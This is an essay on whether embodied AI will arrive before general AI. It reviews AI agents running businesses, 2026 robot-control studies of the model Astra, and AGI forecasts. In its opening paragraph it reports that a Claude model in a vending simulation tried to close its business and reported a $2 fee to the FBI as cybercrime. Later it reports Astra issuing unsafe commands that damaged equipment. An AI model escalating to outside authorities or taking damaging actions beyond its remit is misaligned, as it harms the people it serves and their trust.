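Simulated businesses allow longer trials. *AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) had five language models manage 20 vending machines for 180 simulated days. Four earned less than a simple program that restocked by fixed rules. In an earlier vending simulation by Andon Labs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried to close its business and then reported the continuing $2 daily fee to the FBI as cybercrime. Andon Labs' founders say in Latent Space's *Reality* that early models usually broke down before the simulated year ended, while current ones always complete it.

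Andon Labs also put an agent called Luna in charge of a real shop in San Francisco. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reports that Luna started with $100,000 and a shop that costs $7,500 a month to rent. Luna was down $62,000 after four months, according to Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000*. Rent alone would account for $30,000 of that. Luna approved every request for time off, even when this left nobody to open the shop.

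People who direct AI agents themselves do much better. The Irish Times' *No employees and prototypes within days* (2026) quotes an investor who has seen companies make tens of millions within a year without venture capital. A founder said his company had done 18 months of software development in three. Both have something to promote, but their claims suggest that agents can already do much of the work in an online business when a person chooses the product and notices when things go wrong.

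So the main thing the agents lacked in these trials was judgment about customers, money and honesty. They already had access to the whole internet, and neither a more detailed simulated world nor a body would obviously help. *Towards a happy future with AI employers* describes how Andon Labs asked its office agent, Bengt, to get a gym assembled. Bengt found a worker online, gave him instructions by phone, watched through a camera and paid him. An agent that can hire people can get physical work done without a body, though it still needs a person to do the work.

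### What language models may be missing

In September 2026, Yann LeCun called large language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, according to Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence*. He thinks an intelligent system needs a world model that predicts the results of its possible actions.

Astra's play on ARC-AGI-3 is evidence that a language model can build a world model. ARC Prize found that Astra invented a compact notation for each game's objects and rules, and for the moves it planned. In a set-up where it could also write code, it wrote one program to find routes through a maze with guards and another to predict the guards' movements, and it used a third to compare its predictions with what happened. That closely fits LeCun's description of a world model.

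LeCun could answer, correctly, that a few lines of code can simulate a maze but not a towel. His objection then applies to physical skill, and it counts against general intelligence only if general intelligence includes physical skill. His original objection was to systems trained on language alone, whereas current models also train on images and practise in software.

In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features of human concepts*, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested more directly what is missing. They compared people's and language models' ratings of thousands of words on features such as how pleasant a thing is, how strongly people experience it by sight or smell, and how much they use their hands or feet with it. The models' ratings matched people's well on features unrelated to the senses or movement, less well on sensory features, and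 least well on movement. Models also trained on images came closer to people's ratings on features related to vision.

This supports the idea that text leaves out part of what people learn through their bodies, and suggests that developers can restore some of it with pictures. Movement and touch are harder to restore because few recordings contain them. But the study measured how closely the models' ratings matched people's, and a model could rate a hammer differently than a carpenter would and still design a good house. The tested models were also much weaker than Astra.

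*Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) describes an AI agent that ran a café and ordered 120 eggs although the café had no stove. When the staff objected, it suggested using a high-speed oven, until they pointed out that the eggs would probably explode. Someone with cooking experience might have noticed the problem sooner, but many texts mention that eggs can explode when heated quickly, so the agent may well have had the knowledge and failed to use it.

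### Learning after training

People keep learning throughout their working lives, while most language models stop changing once their developers release them. A model can learn within a conversation, but it loses whatever doesn't fit into its input or its notes.

Luna forgot the lateness policy it had written itself, and one worker at the shop had been late for 17 of 23 shifts by the time Luna dismissed her, according to Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*. An employee told the New York Times, as quoted in Entrepreneur, that she had to "boss the boss" because Luna forgot things. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) lists this as one reason to doubt that agents can support themselves, since a business has to adapt over time and agents can't yet reliably modify themselves. Andon Labs has likewise found that models are good at writing tools for other people but bad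 at recognising which tools they need themselves.

Ma and Narayanan define learning from experience broadly enough to include changes to an agent's "external states", so a model that writes useful notes is learning by their standard. Better notes can greatly improve a model's performance. On ARC-AGI-3, preserving Astra's earlier reasoning and condensing its history raised its best score from 62.7% to 99.9%. OpenAI has also given Astra an experimental way to keep notes through long programming sessions and search its earlier work.

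However, a job can last years, while a game lasts hours. A shop manager has to learn which suppliers are reliable and which customers complain, and much of that is hard to put into notes. This may be the most serious objection, but it gives no reason to expect embodied AI first, because a robot controlled by a network with fixed weights has the same problem.

### What would count as the first general AI?

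When OpenAI released Astra on 3 September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, said he personally believed the company had reached artificial general intelligence (AGI). According to Axios, he told reporters "it might be about this model" and ended with "Welcome to the AGI era". If he is right, AI without a body has reached AGI first. But he left users to decide whether Astra meets the definition, so his statement is weak evidence that it does.

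ARC Prize tested the same model and declined to call it AGI, which it defines as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Astra was more efficient than people in the games, but ARC Prize notes that the games have fixed rules and clear goals, unlike the real world. Taken literally, "any skill" would also include plumbing and nursing, which no test on a screen can measure.

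The forecasting site Metaculus has two questions about when general AI will arrive, and only one includes a robotics test. The question on "weakly general AI" requires a system that can pass language and mathematics tests and learn the old Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*. The question on the "first general AI system" also requires the system to assemble a complicated model car when connected to a suitable robot. On 26 July 2026, the forecasts were August 2028 without the robotics test and October 2032 with it.

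The question with the robotics test also includes a tougher conversation test and harder exams, so that four-year gap doesn't cleanly measure how much harder the physical part is. Because its requirements are stricter in almost every respect, its date could hardly be earlier than the other question's.

The Forecasting Research Institute's definition of AGI excludes most physical work but sets a higher standard for the rest. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), AGI has to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree such a system exists before 2100. Assuming it does, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, who have unusually good forecasting records.

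| Standard | Physical tasks | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Brockman's personal view | Not required | September 2026 |
| Metaculus, weakly general AI | Not required | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, first general AI system | Assembling a model car | October 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute | Mostly excluded | 2050 (experts), 2047 (superforecasters) |
| ARC Prize | Included, if "any skill" is literal | No date given |

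The Institute's dates are about 15 years later than the Metaculus date for a system that includes a robot, even though the Institute's definition leaves out most physical work. The forecasts evidently depend more on how well a system must perform, and in how many occupations, than on whether it must do physical work. Both sets of forecasts predate Astra's release, and the Institute has said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

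Forecasts for general-purpose robots are rarer and vaguer. Wang Xingxing forecasts humanoids that can cope with unfamiliar places in three to ten years, or between about 2029 and 2036, while Goldberg's doubts suggest they will arrive after 2035. Wang's robots would arrive after the Metaculus date for weakly general AI but well before the Institute's date for AGI. Whether these forecasts put robots or general AI first depends on the definition of general AI.

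## Can a general-purpose language model control a robot?

Connecting a language model to a robot tests whether embodied AI will come first more directly than any forecast can. If a model built mainly for digital work can also control a robot, physical skill may follow general AI rather than lead to it, because a company could develop the intelligence in software and add robots later. If the model fails, digital training probably leaves out something that AI would learn through a body. Within two months of GPT-6 Astra's release in September 2026, at least four research groups had tried using it to control a robot.

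Robot developers usually divide the work between a language model, which decides what to do (for example, put a cup on a shelf), and a policy trained on robot data, which chooses the movements. *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) removed the robot-trained policy, so the language model, Astra, had to choose every movement itself.

### One turn of the control loop

Their simulated robot has two arms, each with a gripper and a camera at the wrist, and a third camera that looks down on the table. If its task is to pick up a pair of scissors, one turn works like this:

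1. **Observation.** The model receives the written task, three colour images, the position of both grippers and the angles of the arms' 12 joints.
2. **Choice.** It names a target for one or both grippers, such as a point just above the scissors with the gripper open and turned 45 degrees. Seven numbers describe each gripper: three for position, three for orientation and one for how far it is open.
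3. **Conversion.** Ordinary software calculates which joint angles would put the gripper there and plans a path. If the target is out of reach, the model gets an error message and the robot stays still.
4. **Movement.** The simulator carries out the path.
5. **Feedback.** The model receives new images and learns how far the gripper ended up from the target.

The loop repeats up to 100 times, and the simulator determines whether the task is complete. The model keeps its earlier notes but only the two latest sets of images. It gets no depth measurements, so it has to judge distances from flat images.

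In a similar set-up, *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (Joint Research Team, 2026) found that Astra's success rate fell from 15.6% to 9.7% when it had to specify the joint angles itself instead of leaving them to software. People rarely describe a movement by the angle of their elbow, so Astra may have had few such descriptions to learn from.

### From almost nothing to first place

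Earlier models could hardly do this. Zhang and colleagues cite Anthropic's *Claude Plays Robotics* (July 2026), in which successive frontier models completed more of the intermediate steps in a set of simulated tasks but finished between 0 and 5.5% of the tasks.

Two months later, Zhang and colleagues tested Astra on RoboDojo, a benchmark of 42 simulated tasks, and compared it with the published scores of 40 policies trained on robot data. The researchers gave Astra no robot training, and it attempted each task 50 times, for a total of 2,100 attempts. Astra had the highest average success rate, 22.48%, followed by the best robot policy, DM0.5, at 19.34%. GPT-5.5 scored only 0.88% with the same controls, and DeepSeek-Flash 1.92% in a shorter test, so the software that converts targets into movements can't explain Astra's score.

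| Type of task | GPT-6 Astra | DM0.5 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended instructions | 31.0% | 2.1% | 2.8% |
| Varied objects and layouts | 30.5% | 11.0% | 0% |
| Memory | 38.7% | 47.4% | 1.7% |
| Long sequences | 8.3% | 19.5% | 0% |
| Precision | 4.0% | 16.8% | 0% |
| Average | 22.5% | 19.3% | 0.9% |

*Source: Zhang and colleagues.*

Astra's lead depends on the open-ended tasks, for which RoboDojo provides no demonstrations, so the robot policies had nothing specific to learn from. Without that category, Astra would average 20.4% and DM0.5 23.7%. Including these tasks is fair, since being "general" largely means coping with tasks nobody has demonstrated. But the results show that Astra was better at tasks that were new to the robot policies, not at handling objects in general.

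The difference is clearer in individual tasks. Astra completed an equation with the right symbol in 40% of attempts, while no robot policy ever did. In a task based on mahjong, Astra could identify the tile that matched its opponent's play but never completed the task, while one robot policy succeeded 90% of the time. When Astra built a tower, it knocked over the existing blocks as it reached for the next one.

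The comparison was slightly unequal because the language models received a description of each task and its scoring, while the robot policies' published results came from runs without that text. Zhang and colleagues also can't rule out that Astra saw material about the benchmark in training, but this seems unlikely to explain much, since the paper introducing RoboDojo appeared only in July 2026.

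They also interfered with the controls to see whether Astra would notice. On eight pick-up tasks that it normally solved, they reversed the direction of its coordinates without telling it. Astra still solved four. In one of them it moved the gripper, looked at the wrist camera, and wrote that it had confused forward and back. When they added a random shift of about ten centimetres to every movement, it solved three. These samples are tiny, and the permitted range of coordinates hinted at the reversal. But Ma and Narayanan think an agent learns about causes by acting, seeing an unexpected result and changing its next action, and here a model trained mainly for software was doing that with a simulated arm.

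### Why coarse movements work and fine ones don't

In *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control*, Zhou, Hou and colleagues (2026) repeated part of the RoboDojo test with their own control software. Astra succeeded in 26.9% of attempts, a little more than Zhang and colleagues had found, so the basic result doesn't depend on one group's set-up. However, Astra had demonstrations to consult in this test and made only ten attempts per task.

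Across five benchmarks, Astra completed 73% of the tasks that depended on understanding the instruction, but only 36% of those that needed precision. Many tasks count towards both figures, and the two groups differ in other ways, so this isn't a clean comparison of the two abilities.

Astra struggles partly because it misjudges distance. In three examples, its depth estimates were off by an average of 1.9 to 3.8 centimetres. A gripper can still close around a bottle with an error of two centimetres, but it can't fit a plug into a socket. On four difficult tasks, exact depth maps raised success from 47.5% to 67.5%, but about a third of attempts still failed.

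Astra also has trouble foreseeing what a movement will do. In one task, it had to open a drawer and put a bowl inside. It opened the drawer first, which blocked its way to the bowl. Zhou and colleagues built a set of tasks with simple instructions but awkward geometry to isolate this weakness, and Astra succeeded in 11.1% of them.

Touch helped more than depth did. On five simulated tasks, Astra succeeded 14% of the time with cameras alone, 30% when it also received images from touch sensors, and 50% when it received the forces as written numbers instead. Astra could use the force readings without a large archive of touch recordings to learn from, which is encouraging because few such recordings exist. Perhaps it had learned from text what a rising force means before a connector has gone in. A real robot would still need sensors that measure those forces.

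Robot hands with fingers are harder to control than grippers. On a benchmark that uses a humanoid's hands, Astra succeeded in 19% of attempts, while the best robot-trained model reached 60.5%. The robot company Galbot tested finer finger control in *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026). A simulated hand started with a cylinder in its grasp and had to keep turning it to follow a moving target. A policy trained for that one task kept the cylinder within tolerance of the target 76.9% of the time, compared with 0.5% for Astra. Astra usually kept hold of the cylinder but hardly rotated it. Turning it requires some fingers to let go and take a new position while others hold on, which Astra seldom managed.

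### Demonstrations and extra attempts

The highest scores come from the Joint Research Team, which tried to find Astra's upper limit by giving it two advantages on 12 simulated benchmarks.

The first was time to study before most of the tests. Astra went through the demonstrations that developers normally use to train robot policies, then wrote a package of instructions, example movements, pictures and small programs. It could consult this package during the test but not change it. On four tasks with a simulated humanoid, this preparation raised its success rate from 70.8% to 90.8%.

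Zhang and colleagues had found the opposite. When they showed Astra a single demonstration recorded with the objects in different places, its success rate fell from 22.9% to 17.9%, or to 12.9% when the demonstration was given in words. Zhou and colleagues' results suggest that a little information about a different scene can mislead Astra, while detailed information gives it movements it can adapt. The first and last frames of a demonstration lowered success from 64% to 46%, but a combination of frames, written steps and recorded movements raised it to 86%. The Joint Research Team's packages were more detailed still, but they helped less on tasks unlike those in the demonstrations.

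Astra's second advantage was that it could take up to ten times the usual number of steps. This roughly tripled its success rate on RoboDojo, to 81.9%, because it could detect a missed grasp and try again.

That figure is a poor basis for comparing Astra with robot policies, whose published scores come from the normal step limit. The simulator also gives Astra feedback that a robot in a kitchen wouldn't get. It ends an attempt as soon as the task succeeds, so an attempt that continues is a sign that something is still wrong. While assembling a jigsaw puzzle, Astra reported that all the pieces were in place, but when the attempt didn't end, it kept adjusting them until it had pulled them apart again.

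Extra steps help only if a mistake can be undone. In one attempt, Astra knocked over a cup and could not have put the spilled liquid back, however many more steps it took. In another, it had put away a laptop and hung up a pair of headphones, but then knocked the headphones down while straightening one earcup.

### What happened on real robots

Zhang and colleagues abandoned their hardware trials because Astra repeatedly gave unsafe or physically unreasonable commands. Some of these damaged equipment, but nobody was hurt. Of the 33 attempts they kept, one fully succeeded, at stacking bowls. Because these attempts are a selection, they don't properly measure how often Astra succeeds.

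The Joint Research Team got much further with eight robots, from single arms to a humanoid. A person gave Astra basic written information, such as the joint limits and camera positions, and sometimes where to grip an object. Attempts normally had a 60-minute limit rather than a step limit, and an operator stood by with an emergency stop.

| Task | Successes |
|---|---|
| Picking up and placing rigid objects | 17 of 18 |
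| Folding cloth, one single-arm robot | 2 of 4 |
| Finding things with a wheeled robot | 9 of 23 |
| Inserting a plug, three robots | 0 of 11 |

*Source: Joint Research Team.*

The order runs from easiest to hardest to simulate, with rigid objects first and tight contact last. But these tests involved no simulator, so bad simulated physics can't explain why Astra failed with the plug. Eleven failures make reliable insertion very unlikely, but they don't prove that Astra could never have succeeded. A robot that succeeds 24% of the time would fail 11 times in a row about once in 20.

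Zhou and colleagues also ran tests on real robots and report 40% success overall, with basic pick-and-place reliable and some other tasks failing every time. The groups agree about which kind of task works, but their percentages can't be combined because the robots and tasks differed.

Two of the Joint Research Team's cases show how much a model's success depends on the setup around it. Astra failed all three attempts to grasp an object using a robot with two five-fingered hands. After people wrote grasping movements for it, it succeeded three times out of three, so much of the manual skill came from people. Astra deserves more credit in the other case, where a robot had to put a flower into a vase but the camera on the arm holding the flower couldn't see the vase's opening. Astra moved the other arm until its camera could see the opening, then completed the task. Human operators seldom do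 this when they record demonstrations, because they can look at the vase themselves.

Retrying had greatly raised the simulated scores, but it was often impossible on physical robots. When a gripper touched the table while folding cloth, the safety system stopped the robot, which usually ended the attempt. Repeated grasping heated a robot hand's finger motors to 62 °C, the limit Astra had set, and both attempts at collecting flowers ended because the robot's torso overheated.

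### Thirty seconds of motion in almost three hours

Most of these scores come from simulators that pause while the model computes its next command, so a ball on a slope stops rolling until the command arrives. On RoboDojo, the normal step limits allow between 8 and 76 seconds of movement, but the Joint Research Team's attempts needed 55 minutes of computing on average. With ten times the steps, an attempt took more than three hours.

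Walking needs more decisions per second than almost anything else a robot does. In Galbot's walking test, Astra had to describe a humanoid's motion half a second at a time, and a separate controller tried to follow each description. Each reply contained 1,625 numbers, including the position and speed of 29 joints. Astra had five attempts and kept notes between them. On the last, the robot stayed upright for 30 seconds of simulated time but got only 2.6 metres closer to its goal and was still 6.5 metres away. A motion generator trained for the purpose reached the goal in 13 seconds.

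Those 30 seconds took 250 calls to Astra, which averaged 39.86 seconds each:

250 × 39.86 = 9,965 seconds, or about 2 hours and 46 minutes

Astra would have to be 332 times faster to control walking this way in real time, and a physical robot would fall over long before the first reply arrived. Faster chips and smaller models may close some of that gap, but closing all of it would take more than eight doublings in speed.

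Astra can instead leave the legs to a fast controller and decide only where to go. On a real humanoid, the Joint Research Team let Astra send turning and walking commands to the manufacturer's controller, and the robot reached its target in all three attempts. Galbot tested Astra in simulated buildings, where it navigated by choosing short moves and turns. Astra reached the goal on 46 of 50 routes described in English, compared with 36 for the best specialised navigation model Galbot tested.

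Astra can also avoid the delay by writing a controller in advance. Zhang and colleagues asked it for a program that would play a simulated piano with two robot hands, sending 45 joint commands every twentieth of a second. After 33 tries in a fast simulator, which took about half an hour, the program played "Twinkle, Twinkle, Little Star" with a score of 0.90, where 1 means playing every correct note and no wrong ones. A policy trained by reinforcement learning scored 0.89. But the skill was rather narrow. The same program scored only 0.68 when the researchers moved the tune up two semitones, and Astra reached 0.60 on a passage of Chopin after 150 tries.

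### A household that keeps running

To find out how much Astra's pauses to think matter, the Joint Research Team built a one-bedroom apartment in NVIDIA's Isaac Sim where time keeps passing during them. The simulated robot continues with its last command until a new one arrives, so if it was told to hold a pan, it keeps holding the pan while the food cooks. Astra sees only through the robot's cameras and gets no demonstrations.

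The tasks are the kind of requests people make, such as making breakfast before somebody leaves in 15 minutes. A household robot also has to do things nobody mentions, like closing the fridge and turning off the stove. Most existing benchmarks check only whether the scene has reached a required state. One counts bacon as cooked even if it has burned, and doesn't require the robot to turn off the stove.

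The team sketched a better way to score breakfast. Toast alone would be worth 0.5, toast with an egg 0.8, and toast with an egg and coffee 1. The meal keeps its full value for 15 minutes and then loses value steadily until it is worth nothing after 30. If we multiply the two, toast after ten minutes scores 0.5, while the full breakfast after 25 minutes scores:

1 × (30 − 25) / 15 = 0.33

Under this rule, a slower and more careful robot can be a worse one.

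Astra did badly in the examples the team describes. It correctly decided to turn off the burner once an egg had set, but the decision took eight seconds. The burner went off about 90 seconds after the egg had set, and by then the egg was charred. While putting away groceries, Astra opened the fridge for the milk, then started carrying fruit and left the door open for almost eight minutes. It pushed an unfamiliar tap instead of turning it, and the sink overflowed. While making breakfast, it held the fridge door open but stood where the door blocked its free arm from reaching the bacon. When it let go of the door to reach inside, the door swung shut.

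A faster model might have saved the egg, but it might not have closed the fridge, because Astra had plenty of time to do that and seems to have lost track of the door. With the tap and the bacon, Astra had trouble knowing how an object moves and where the robot's own body is, as supporters of embodiment would expect. However, the team selected a few telling failures and gives no success rates, so readers can't tell how often Astra completes a household task. Astra also had no chance to practise in the apartment beforehand, as a person in a new home would gradually do.

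### Sharing the work with a robot-trained policy

If Astra plans well but moves badly, the obvious remedy is to combine it with a policy that moves well. Both Galbot and the Joint Research Team tried this with π0.5, one of the vision-language-action models Hickok tested.

Letting Astra set goals for π0.5 didn't help. In the Joint Research Team's RoboDojo tests, π0.5 succeeded 6.9% of the time on its own and 5.8% of the time with goals from Astra. The pair did much better when π0.5 proposed movements and Astra could accept, change or reject them before the robot moved.

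| Test | π0.5 alone | Astra alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboDojo (Joint Research Team) | 6.9% | 15.6% | 25.8% |
| RoboDojo, ten tasks (Galbot) | 15.7% | 26% | 48% |
| RoboLab, ten tasks (Galbot) | 36% | 98% | 92% |
| RoboCasa365, all 15 tasks (Galbot) | 22.7% | 33.3% | 38.7% |
| RoboCasa365, five unfamiliar tasks (Galbot) | 4% | 56% | 36% |

When Galbot combined π0.5 and Astra on RoboDojo, 86% of the movements came directly from π0.5, and Astra intervened in the rest. A few well-timed corrections from Astra can rescue an attempt. In a separate test with robot hands, π0.5 was about to release a disk that was still above the stack. Astra lowered the disk until it touched the stack, then let π0.5 release it and withdraw the hand.

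How much π0.5 helps Astra depends on whether π0.5 has learned something relevant. It had trained on RoboDojo's demonstrations, but on the five unfamiliar RoboCasa365 tasks it was nearly useless alone, and Astra did better without it. There were only 25 attempts at those tasks, and the difference between Astra alone and the combination over all 75 attempts could easily be chance. Still, the pattern fits Zhang and colleagues' results, where robot training helped most with movements a policy had practised.

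Using π0.5 was also cheaper. Galbot's 50 RoboDojo attempts used 625 million tokens with π0.5 and 1.13 billion without it. The Joint Research Team estimates a price of roughly one dollar per million tokens, because most are repeated input, which costs little to process again. At that rate, each success cost about $26 with π0.5 and $87 without it. That is far too expensive for putting bottles in a bin, although token prices may fall.

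### Did Astra train on robot data?

All this would be strong evidence about whether embodied AI will come first if Astra had learned only from text, images, video and software. Nobody outside OpenAI can be sure that it did. OpenAI's launch announcement describes Astra as a model for computer use, programming, science and professional work. It reports no robot tests, and it neither mentions nor rules out training on robot recordings or in simulated bodies. OpenAI had also been hiring for its new robotics team a year before the launch.

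If OpenAI added robot data between GPT-5.5 and Astra, that might explain the jump from 0.88% to 22.48%, but so might other changes, such as better computer use. Like controlling a robot, using a computer requires a model to look at an image, name an exact position and check what happened. A model that got better at locating a button might therefore also get better at locating a pair of scissors. On ScreenSpot-Pro, a test of locating small items on a screen, OpenAI reports 92.7% for Astra and 76.9% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

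Astra's weaknesses are some evidence that it did not get thousands of hours of training on robot movements. It does worst at insertion, finger control and walking, where policies trained on such data have their clearest advantage, and best at tasks that need language and reasoning. This pattern is still quite compatible with a moderate amount of training in simulated rooms.

If Astra did train on robot data, its results would show that one model can learn digital and physical work together, but not that digital training produces physical skill. OpenAI could settle whether it did by describing the training data. Otherwise, somebody would have to repeat the tests with an equally capable model whose training data are public.
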